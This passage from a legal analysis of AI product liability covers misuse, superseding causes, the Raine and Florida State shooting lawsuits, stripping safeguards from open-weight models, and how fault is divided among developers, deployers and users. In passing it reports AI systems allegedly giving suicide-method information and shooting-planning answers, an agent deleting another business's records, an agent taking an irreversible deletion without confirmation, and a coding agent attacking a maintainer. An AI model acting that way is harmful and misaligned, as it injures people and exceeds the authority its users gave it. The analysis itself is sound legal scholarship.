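The consumer-expectations test largely avoids these problems, because the plaintiff does not have to say what the developer should have done differently. Like other forms of strict liability, it therefore gives developers a reason to do whatever prevents the failure, including better training. But it applies only to failures that ordinary people can judge. If an agent made a subtle error in a hospital's software, the plaintiff would probably have to use the risk-utility test and hope that the developer had kept records of a safer alternative.

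## Deciding when misuse or modification relieves the developer

A victim who proves that a model's design was defective can still lose if the court blames the harm on someone else. The developer may argue that the user misused the model, that a criminal chose to hurt people, or that another company altered the model after its release. A court normally asks first whether the use was foreseeable and whether the design should have guarded against it. It then considers whether a later act was independent enough to relieve the developer of liability, and whether the victim was partly at fault.

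### Foreseeable misuse and the duty to guard against it

Makers must plan for foreseeable misuse, meaning wrong or unintended use they should have expected. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a drunk driver was driving at over 100 miles an hour when the tread came off a tyre that was unsafe at such speeds. A federal appeals court still held Ford liable for failing to warn about the tyres, because the company had marketed the car for its performance and could expect some buyers to drive it very fast.

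Foreseeability rules out few claims against the developer of a general-purpose model, because people will predictably ask a chatbot about suicide, guns and naked pictures of their classmates. Liability depends much more on whether the developer should have done something about these requests.

*Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022) concerned the same speed display as *Lemmon*, but the victims were not using the app. A driver was using it to record her speed, more than 100 miles an hour, when she crashed into them. Georgia's highest court allowed their claim, holding that a manufacturer must take reasonable care in choosing among designs to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025, *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products*).

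A maker doesn't have a duty to prevent every misuse it can foresee. A knife maker knows that some buyers will stab people, but it can't make a knife that cuts only vegetables. An AI model can refuse some requests and answer others, so a safer design is possible more often than it is for a knife. But the model has to infer what the user intends, and most people who ask about ammunition intend nothing criminal.

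### When a later act relieves the developer

A superseding cause is a later act so independent that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Crimes are the usual example. Under section 448 of the *Restatement (Second)*, a crime relieves a careless defendant who merely gave the criminal an opportunity, unless the defendant should have realised that someone was likely to take it. Section 449 adds that an act does not relieve the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

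In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), two teenagers stole chemicals from a high school and left them in bushes, where an eight-year-old found them and was burned. New York's highest court held that the theft did not relieve the school authorities, because the risk of young people taking the chemicals was the reason to lock them up. If theft excused the authorities, their duty to prevent it would mean nothing. Similarly, a developer at fault for leaving out a safeguard against helping attackers cannot use an attack as its excuse. But the victim first has to show that the developer had a duty to include the safeguard.

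California's Assembly Bill 316 added a section to the Civil Code that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI acted independently. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. For example, if a developer's agent breaks into a company's computers, the developer cannot plead that the agent acted by itself, but it can still blame a criminal who was advised by its chatbot.

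The victim's own fault usually reduces damages rather than barring them. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), California's highest court applied this approach to strict product liability in a case about a driver who had been drinking and was not wearing a seat belt. A third party who never used the AI system will seldom have any fault that would reduce their damages.

### *Raine*: misuse by the victim

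In *Raine*, OpenAI blames Adam Raine, the 16-year-old who died. According to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*, he began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. PC Gamer reports that they allege the chatbot told him his thoughts were valid and, from early 2025, gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege, as the law firm Tyson & Mendes highlights, that OpenAI had the technical ability to detect such a crisis and intervene but did not use it.

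In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by Futurism. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also relied on its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and on a clause in its terms that limits its liability, according to Asianet Newsable.

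The usage policies are weak evidence that the use was unforeseeable, because a company that bans conversations about self-harm evidently expects some users to have them. The liability clause may not protect the company either. Minors in California can cancel most of their contracts, and the state's highest court held in *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964) that a car dealer could not escape strict liability through a contract limiting its warranty.

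The referrals to help are better evidence for OpenAI, because they suggest that a safeguard existed and often worked. Adam's parents can reply that a chatbot designed to recognise 100 times that a user is suicidal should not also give him information about methods. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to whether a safer chatbot would have saved him. They could also weaken OpenAI's defence, because he allegedly told the chatbot about them, which was more reason for it to respond carefully.

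American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions for defendants who have a duty to prevent it, such as psychiatric hospitals. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that a church's counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot has even less responsibility for its users than a counsellor. But the counsellors were accused of failing to act, whereas ChatGPT allegedly supplied instructions. If a jury finds that the design was defective because ChatGPT gave such instructions to suicidal users, the reasoning in *Kush* suggests that the suicide should not relieve OpenAI of liability.

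A jury could still reduce the damages for Adam's own fault. It would normally judge him against a reasonable person of his age. A large reduction would be hard to justify, because his vulnerability was the reason he needed the safeguard.

### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and another man at Florida State University. In May 2026 Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner. Her *Complaint* (2026) draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained.

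Joshi alleges that Ikner had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT over several months. He told it that he was lonely and depressed, discussed earlier school shootings and uploaded photographs of guns. He asked how many victims it would take for a school shooting to make national news and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered both. On the day of the attack, he asked what would happen to someone who carried out a shooting at the university, and ChatGPT described the legal process. The system never sent the conversation to a human reviewer.

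According to Joshi, these chats together would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was planning an attack. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) replies that ChatGPT gave neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously show murderous intent. In *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, Martin (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise says the answers were factual and publicly available and did not encourage violence. The company calls ChatGPT a general-purpose tool and says it shared Ikner's account with the police, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting* (2026).

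Reason has a point about most of the questions taken separately. A student might want to avoid the lunchtime crowd, and a journalist might ask what makes national news. Joshi's case depends on whether a reasonable design would have considered the questions together. She alleges that a few days before the shooting, ChatGPT recalled in a supportive reply that Ikner had recently become a Christian. If it could draw on earlier chats for that reply, a jury might ask why it could not also use them to notice danger.

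In September 2026 OpenAI moved to dismiss the case, and no ruling had emerged by early December. According to Law360's summary, the company argues that it had no duty to warn anyone, and this argument has strong support. American law does not usually require people to control what others do. One exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient had threatened. But a Florida appeals court refused to impose such a duty on a psychiatrist in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), and a chatbot company has a weaker relationship with its users than a psychiatrist has with a patient.

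Joshi also argues that ChatGPT should have withdrawn from these conversations, so her design claim does not depend on OpenAI having to warn anyone. Florida law gives her some support. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop sold a rifle to a very drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. Florida's highest court held that the shop could be liable for her injuries, even though he had fired the gun. However, the buyer was visibly drunk, while Ikner's alleged plan had to be inferred from months of chats.

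Causation could be harder to prove. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT explained how to use a shotgun, but also that the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner switched to a handgun. The shotgun advice therefore probably caused neither death. The answer about crowds is more closely connected to the attack, since it identified lunchtime as the busiest time and the shooting began just before noon. But a student at the university could have guessed the busiest time without a chatbot.

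The court's decision may affect other victims too. A survivor filed a separate federal suit against OpenAI in August, according to Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026). The families of people killed and injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, are also suing the company, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

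### Open requests and defeated safeguards

In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a federal case in New York, the plaintiff alleges that an AI chatbot, at users' request, altered photographs of her to show her in sexually explicit and demeaning ways. She sued only the chatbot's developer and did not identify the users (National Law Review, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, 2026). Her claims include design defect, failure to warn, negligence, public nuisance and violation of her privacy rights.

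xAI can still blame users who are left out of the lawsuit, and their fault may affect how much xAI has to pay. But xAI would have a weaker superseding-cause argument than OpenAI has in Florida. A request to undress a real woman in a photograph reveals the misuse without a review of earlier chats. xAI's system also makes the harmful image itself, whereas Ikner still had to obtain guns, drive to the campus and shoot people.

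A developer has a much better defence when it built a reasonable safeguard and the user deliberately defeated it. Courts have not yet decided how much effort by the user should relieve the developer. A sensible test would be whether the developer could have stopped this kind of user at a reasonable cost. The hours the user spent would be a poor measure, because a method that took an expert months to find may take someone else a minute to copy.

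Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model. A plain refusal stops 700 of them. Another 250 get around it by copying methods already in circulation, and the remaining 50 can find new ones. The table uses invented figures to compare three safeguards at two levels of harm per successful misuse.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | People stopped | Harm prevented at $10,000 each | Harm prevented at $1m each |
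|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse plainly harmful requests | $1m | 700 | $7m | $700m |
| Fix methods already circulating | $0.5m | 250 | $2.5m | $250m |
| Strengthen the model against new methods | $20m | 25 | $0.25m | $25m |

If the harms are $10,000 each, as they might be for small frauds, the first two safeguards are worth their cost and the third isn't. A developer that adopted the first two then has a good argument that a skilled attacker's act was a superseding cause. If the harms are $1m each, the third safeguard is also worth its cost, and a developer that skipped it should not escape liability just because the attacker worked hard. Developers should have to withstand more effort from attackers when the possible harm is more serious.

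This test gives developers a reason to keep improving their safeguards. A developer that learns of a new way to bypass them and doesn't block it for months will struggle to argue that the next use was unforeseeable. The law can also deter users. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes criminal offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails.

### Liability for helping a wrongdoer

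A victim can also sue a developer for aiding and abetting the user's wrong. The victim need not show that the product was defective, but must show that the developer knew much more than negligence requires. The leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law. The law applies to anyone who aids and abets an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money, failed to remove enough of its posts, and recommended some of them.

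The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong in a way that helps it succeed. Courts consider knowledge and assistance together, so weak evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other. The court contrasted the companies with the defendant in *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), who had for years handled the accounts and correspondence for a burglar's stolen goods. She was held liable for a killing he committed during a break-in, although she was not there.

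The social media companies offered the same services to everyone and had no specific connection with the nightclub attack. The court worried that a broader rule would make phone and email companies liable for their customers' crimes. By the same reasoning, a developer is not liable for its users' crimes merely because it makes a chatbot available to the public, even if it knows that some users are criminals.

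A chatbot's assistance looks more substantial than a social media platform's, because a chatbot writes an answer to each user's question. But an aiding-and-abetting claim also requires the developer to know what it is assisting, and Joshi alleges that ChatGPT did not flag Ikner's conversations for human review. The allegation helps her show that the safeguards were inadequate, but it would make aiding and abetting harder to prove. The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees know, but it is unsettled whether a company also knows what its model has processed. The claim would be much stronger if staff had reviewed an account, recognised a specific plan and let the chatbot keep answering the user's questions.

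Criminal law raises the same difficulty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes the British case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika chatbot that he planned to assassinate the Queen. It replied that this was "very wise". Chail was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. A human who encouraged him in this way could be guilty as an accessory, but only if they intended to assist or encourage the crime, and software cannot have criminal intent under current law.

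On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a law that would impose criminal penalties on businesses that own, control or distribute an AI system that participates in a crime, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. The penalties would include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of the company's activity in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The legislature cannot consider the proposal until March 2027 unless it holds a special session.

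The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) points out that Uthmeier's office did not release the full text of the proposed legislation or specify what a company would have to know or intend to be guilty. If prosecutors did not have to prove knowledge or carelessness, a company could be guilty of a crime that no reasonable safeguard would have prevented. If they had to prove that the company knowingly helped, the law would probably not reach a case in which no employee had read the chats. Requiring proof of recklessness would be a compromise, covering a company that knew its model was helping people plan attacks and consciously ignored the problem.

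### Modified models and released weights

People who alter an AI model often do so by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Section 402A makes a seller liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". States disagree about whether a seller is still liable if it could have expected the change.

New York's rule favours manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the buyer of a plastic-moulding machine cut a hole in its safety gate, and a 17-year-old worker injured his hand. There was evidence that the manufacturer knew about the practice, but the state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a substantial change that disabled a key safety feature, however foreseeable. California's model jury instruction is much less generous, requiring the defendant to prove that the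 modification was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm.

Routine fine-tuning should rarely relieve a developer under either rule. Many developers sell it as a service, so they should expect it. If a hotel chain fine-tunes a chatbot on its booking records and the chatbot later encourages a guest's suicide, the fault may well have been in the original model. But the fine-tuning could also have weakened the model's safeguards, which Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 can happen even when the training examples are harmless. A developer that sells fine-tuning should therefore check that its safeguards survive normal use of the service, and a deployer should test the fine-tuned model before releasing it.

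The two rules matter more when someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model. The developer would cite *Robinson* and argue that removing the safeguards is like cutting a hole in the safety gate. The victim could cite *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), in which the same court allowed a claim against the maker of a forklift with a removable overhead guard. A manufacturer that deliberately makes a product usable without its safety feature may remain liable when someone removes it. Released weights are arguably closer to the forklift, because the developer publishes them in a form that anyone can retrain. The developer could answer that it never intended anyone to use the model without the safeguards.

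New York also separates design claims from warning claims. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), its highest court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of removing a guard even when the removal defeats a design claim. A warning might stop a careless deployer from weakening a model by accident, but it would not stop a criminal who wants the safeguards gone.

In states where the test is foreseeability, a developer that has released a model's weights would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee the removal of safeguards. People have removed them from many open models, and a licence that forbids this only shows that the developer expected someone to try. But the victim would still have to show that releasing the model was unreasonable, by identifying something the developer should have done, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data or withholding the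 weights of an especially capable model. A developer can also remove the safeguards itself before release and test what the model can then do. OpenAI ran such tests on its gpt-oss models in 2025, so other developers would struggle to call them impractical.

The burden of proof may decide many of these cases, because the altered model may be unavailable for testing. If both versions are available, an expert can give them the same prompts. If the original produces ten dangerous replies in 1,000 and the altered version produces 900, the alteration accounts for nearly all of the danger. If the original produces 600, the alteration accounts for only a third. The developer has the original, but the person who altered the model may have the only altered copy, and a criminal may delete it.

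If the evidence is missing, the victim loses under section 402A and the developer loses under California's instruction. There is a good case for California's approach when the developer hosts the model and keeps every version. It is more debatable for open weights, because neither side may have the evidence. One argument for applying it anyway is that the developer, not the victim, chose a form of release that makes evidence likely to disappear. But this could make a developer pay for harm that its unmodified model would never have caused, which would discourage the release of even fairly safe models.

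### Surveillance and over-refusal

Holding developers liable for foreseeable misuse gives them a reason to build safeguards that work on real users, not just in demonstrations. A list of banned words would have done little about Ikner's questions, many of which were harmless on their own. To avoid such claims, a developer would need to improve its model's judgement as well as its filters, so that the model can recognise what a user is probably trying to do.

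But a developer that must detect dangerous users has to monitor everyone. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning violence. If a detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, it flags about 100,000 innocent people, or more than 1,100 for each dangerous user it catches. Sending these names to the police would seriously invade people's privacy and make the few useful reports hard to find. It might also discourage depressed people from telling a chatbot how they feel, or push users towards open models that nobody monitors.

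Models that refuse too much also do harm, though less dramatically. A hunter may need to know whether a gun has a safety catch, and a historian may ask about the Columbine shooters. Strict liability may lead models to withhold useful answers like these, and so may negligence if juries judge each answer with hindsight after a tragedy.

Courts can reduce the harm to innocent users by treating refusing and reporting differently. Refusing to discuss crowd sizes with someone who has been asking about school shootings does little harm if that person is innocent, so a fairly modest suspicion should be enough to require it. Reporting a user to the police can do much more damage if the suspicion is wrong, so a duty to report should arise only when a human reviewer has found a specific and credible threat. Under these rules, Joshi's claim that ChatGPT should have stopped answering is stronger than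 her claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone.

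## Dividing the loss between developer, deployer and user

When several parties contribute to an accident, a jury usually assigns each a percentage of the fault. State law then determines how much each party must pay, so the same percentages can leave a victim with nearly full compensation in one state and very little in another.

### One loss under different rules

Suppose an AI agent running a warehouse's machinery starts a fire, which spreads to the business next door and causes $10m of damage. The jury assigns 30% of the fault to the developer, whose model sometimes ignored stop commands, and 50% to the deployer, which sold the agent without an emergency cut-off. It assigns 15% to the user, the warehouse owner who ignored an alarm, and 5% to the victim, whose sprinklers were broken.

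Most states follow comparative fault, under which courts first subtract the victim's share of the fault from the damages. A victim who is 5% at fault for a $10m loss can therefore recover up to $9.5m. Many of these states also bar recovery if the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%. A few states, including Maryland, keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault by the victim bars the claim.

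Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share of the loss. The developer owes $3.0m, the deployer $5.0m and the user $1.5m. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole $9.5m from any one of them. If all three can pay, the victim receives $9.5m under either rule. The table shows what happens if only the developer can pay.

| Rule for the defendants | Victim collects | Victim bears |
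|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3.0m | $7.0m |
| Joint and several liability | $9.5m | $0.5m |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with more than half the fault | $3.0m | $7.0m |
| Several liability, with uncollectible shares spread over the remaining parties | $8.6m | $1.4m |

The last rule divides the missing $6.5m between the developer and the victim in proportion to their fault, 30 to 5. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that American statutes and courts that reallocate a share in this way nearly always do so in proportion to fault rather than equally.

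A developer that has paid the whole $9.5m can seek contribution, which means recovering from other wrongdoers what it paid beyond its share. Here it could claim $5.0m from the deployer and $1.5m from the user, but neither has any money. Joint and several liability therefore moves the risk of an insolvent defendant from the victim to the other defendants. This is hard on the developer, which pays 95% of the loss with 30% of the fault. But unlike the business next door, the developer chose its customers and could have required them to carry insurance.

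Small changes in the percentages matter because of thresholds. If the warehouse's user were an employee of the deployer, a court would add the employee's 15% to the deployer's 50%, taking the deployer past the halfway mark. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania court added a worker's 19% to the employer's 45%. The total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold, so the employer became liable for the whole loss.

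State law also varies with the type of loss. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for non-economic ones, such as grief. In a suit over a teenager's death, most of the damages may be non-economic. But in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court refused to split non-economic damages among companies that had all helped to sell the same defective product. If a chatbot is a product, its developer and deployer could each owe the full amount.

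Dividing the loss is harder still when someone causes the harm deliberately. Florida has mostly abolished joint and several liability, so defendants usually pay only for their own share of the fault. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's highest court did not let a shop and its landlord reduce their liability by blaming the man who shot a customer in the car park, because they had neglected their duty to protect customers from such attacks. If the same reasoning applied to OpenAI in the Florida State University case and the victim's widow proved negligence, the company could owe the whole loss, even if the gunman was mostly to blame.

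### How mock jurors treated blame for the AI itself

These rules assume that jurors divide fault only among people and companies. In an experiment described in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested what jurors do when they also blame the AI. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 199 Americans with university degrees through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, all involving a loss of $100,000:

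- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system. A scammer uses one of the recordings to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man passes an AI-written diet to a friend and suggests fasting as well. The friend, who has not mentioned his kidney condition, ends up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot. The chatbot later reproduces parts of it for strangers, and the author loses a book deal.
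- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks an agent to speed up his website. It deletes a neighbour's business records from a server they share.

Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault a third time, while a calculator on the screen showed what each defendant might owe.

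In the first phase, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. This was much more common when the AI system had actually caused harm. Participants blamed the AI in about 40% of judgments on the leaked manuscript and 37% on the data loss, compared with 16% on the fake kidnapping and 10% on the weight-loss plan. A tendency to see everyday AI systems as having minds explained little of this. One participant assigned 65% of the fault in the data-loss case to the agent, for deleting important records without asking, and none to the company behind it.

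In the second phase, Nguyen and colleagues measured where this blame went against two benchmarks, because people disagree about where it ought to go. The first is that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's share, which follows if it should answer for everything its system does. By that measure, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI. The second benchmark allows for the possibility that participants might scale up everyone else's share to fill the gap. By that measure, blame moved to the victim or user in 27% of judgments. Both figures count the judgments in which some blame moved, not how much moved.

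The lower figure is better evidence that jurors became harsher towards victims and users, because the higher one also counts people who kept the remaining parties' shares in the same proportions. But raising all the remaining shares in proportion also reduces what the victim can collect. One participant began with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI, and ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. If the deployer had absorbed the AI's share, it would have had 55% of the fault. With a penniless user and several liability, the victim would then have collected $55,000 instead of $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim would have collected $90,000 instead of $75,000. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect for the fault that moved to the user, but not for the fault that moved to the victim.

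In the third phase, one-third of the participants learned only comparative fault and several liability, which are gradual rules. The others learned one rule with a sudden cut-off, such as contributory negligence. Nguyen and colleagues expected these participants to adjust their percentages to help the victim past the cut-off, but few did. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a cut-off, nine in the victim's favour, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. No single rule had a statistically significant effect. With all four combined, the share of judgments on the victim's side of the cut-off rose by 3.9 percentage points.

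Those who crossed a cut-off never mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the whole loss. It justified this by assuming the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the case description contained no such promise. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word.

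This is fairly weak evidence that jurors ignore the consequences of their verdicts. For contributory negligence, only 23% of the judgments started close enough to the cut-off to be a good test. Best and Donohue, who studied real verdicts in 2012, found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so barred the claim. Real jurors also deliberate together and hear from lawyers.

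Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. They point out that Nevada and Oregon, which mostly use several liability, make similar exceptions for toxic spills. The proposal would protect victims when a user is insolvent, but it would let a victim collect all their damages from a small business that was only 1% at fault.

The experiment cannot show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer, because one company filled both roles in every case. Nguyen and colleagues argue that how two such companies divide it is mostly a matter for their contract. That is plausible for two large companies, but it leaves out the victim, who may be able to collect from only one of them.

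### Two decided cases

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault between a company and the user of its automated system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元*, 2026).

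The jury put the compensatory damages at about $129m, so Tesla's one-third share was about $43m. Under Florida's several liability, the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's two-thirds share, about $86m, from Tesla. But the jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200m in punitive damages, more than twice what the division of fault had saved it.

Tesla appealed the verdict. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, 快科技 reports. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. The limit would save Tesla roughly $70m. No ruling had been reported by early December.

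The verdict suggests that a user's obvious carelessness does not free a developer from liability. It offers little guidance on how to divide fault between a developer and a deployer, because Tesla designed the system, sold it and kept updating it.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a deployer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. When the airline refused to refund the difference, he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

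Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because a company is responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. Moffatt sued only the airline, so the tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's supplier should share the cost.

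### Dividing fault by who planned the action

Juries need a principle for choosing the percentages. Yao proposes asking who planned the step that caused the harm, and using the agent's log of instructions, tool calls and approvals to find out. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan and act together, but relies on existing legal rules to decide who pays.

A court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

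1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions in the log connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Was it a high-risk step, such as one that nobody could undo or one that affected outsiders, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

When a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. People who hire a contractor are not usually liable for how the contractor does the work. In the Davos case, the man wanted a speaking slot or meetings, and the agent chose to buy a sponsorship. Yao would look first at whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit. The user would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to sign contracts.

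A person who carries out a plan that the AI proposed is like a professional who relies on a consultant. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would place most of the fault on the lawyers if the system had clearly warned them to check its citations, and more of it on the developer if the system had presented the invented cases as real.

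Under Yao's rule, if an AI agent abandons the user's goal for one of its own, the user owes nothing and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. Yao bases this partly on employment law, where employers aren't liable for an employee's "frolic", such as using the company van for a private trip. That exception explains why the user isn't liable, but not why the developer should be, so the developer's liability has to come from product law.

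An incident can also move between categories. The operator of the coding agent that attacked a software maintainer had told it to find bugs and write about its work. The agent was pursuing the operator's goal at first, but the attack may have gone beyond that goal. The operator's share of the loss would depend on how much freedom he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs.

The method seems to work well for determining the user's share of fault in the PocketOS incident. The agent chose the deletion as a means to a routine task, and the step was plainly high-risk. Unless PocketOS had knowingly waived confirmation for such steps, most of the fault would belong to the companies that supplied the agent. The method is much less useful for dividing that fault between Anthropic and Cursor. Yao often refers to "the developer or deployer" together, and the log may not show whether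 a better model or a stricter permission system should have stopped the deletion.

The companies also control the logs. Yao would let courts hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled the logging. This would encourage companies to keep good records.

### Four statutory approaches

Legislatures can settle some of these questions in advance, as Colorado has done for discrimination in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In a discrimination case where an automated system influenced the decision, the court must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. The act does not create joint and several liability, but leaves it in place where existing law allows it.

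A developer is liable under the act only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants, against the developer's instructions, would probably bear the liability alone. This gives developers a reason to define their systems' intended uses narrowly and less reason to find out how customers use them.

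The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), the Durbin-Hawley bill, puts most of the responsibility on developers. It treats a deployer as a developer only if the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the court must dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer is a party and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may owe everything the developer would have owed. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer, but can expect little if the developer is insolvent.

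Many states protect shops that sell defective products in much the same way. But a shop usually only sells a product, while an AI deployer decides what an agent can control and how closely to watch it. In the warehouse example, the deployer neither modified the model nor deliberately misused it, so the bill would let it leave the case even though it was 50% at fault. The bill does not specify who would then bear the deployer's share. The victim might still be able to sue the deployer under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

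The bill's definitions add to the difficulty. A "deployer" includes anyone who uses an AI system for their own purposes, so PocketOS would be one. A "developer" includes anyone who designs or codes a system, so Cursor could be a developer alongside Anthropic, and the bill has no rule for dividing fault between two developers. If a developer and a deployer are both at fault, each is jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording nearly contradicts itself, because joint and several liability normally means liability for more than one's own portion. The bill does cover financial injury, which would remove a large obstacle for the car rental businesses.

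Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports that some critics find the bill's standards too vague and others fear it would stifle innovation. Even so, Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft released in March 2026, takes much of the same approach. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that the draft also treats deployers as developers if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it, and makes the developer and deployer jointly and severally liable when both contributed to the harm.

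The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states, would make the developer, any distributor and any deployer of a defective model jointly and severally liable, provided that their own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A company that pays could seek contribution from the others. Courts would divide the loss based on how much each company contributed to the harm and to the defect, what it could have known about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. Developers usually know the most about a model, and this would tend to increase their share.

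Under the bill, a court deciding whether a model was defective would also consider whether people could realistically have stopped it in time, whether its safeguards were reasonably hard to defeat, and whether the developer tested it thoroughly before release. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. These factors cover more of a developer's safety work than a comparison with an alternative design would, but most concern tests and controls rather than alignment.

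A developer can avoid liability as the manufacturer if it proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. This defense does not cover routine fine-tuning or any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. The developer of an open-weight model could therefore seldom avoid liability by blaming a user who removed the safeguards.

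| Law or proposal | When a deployer is liable | If the other company cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
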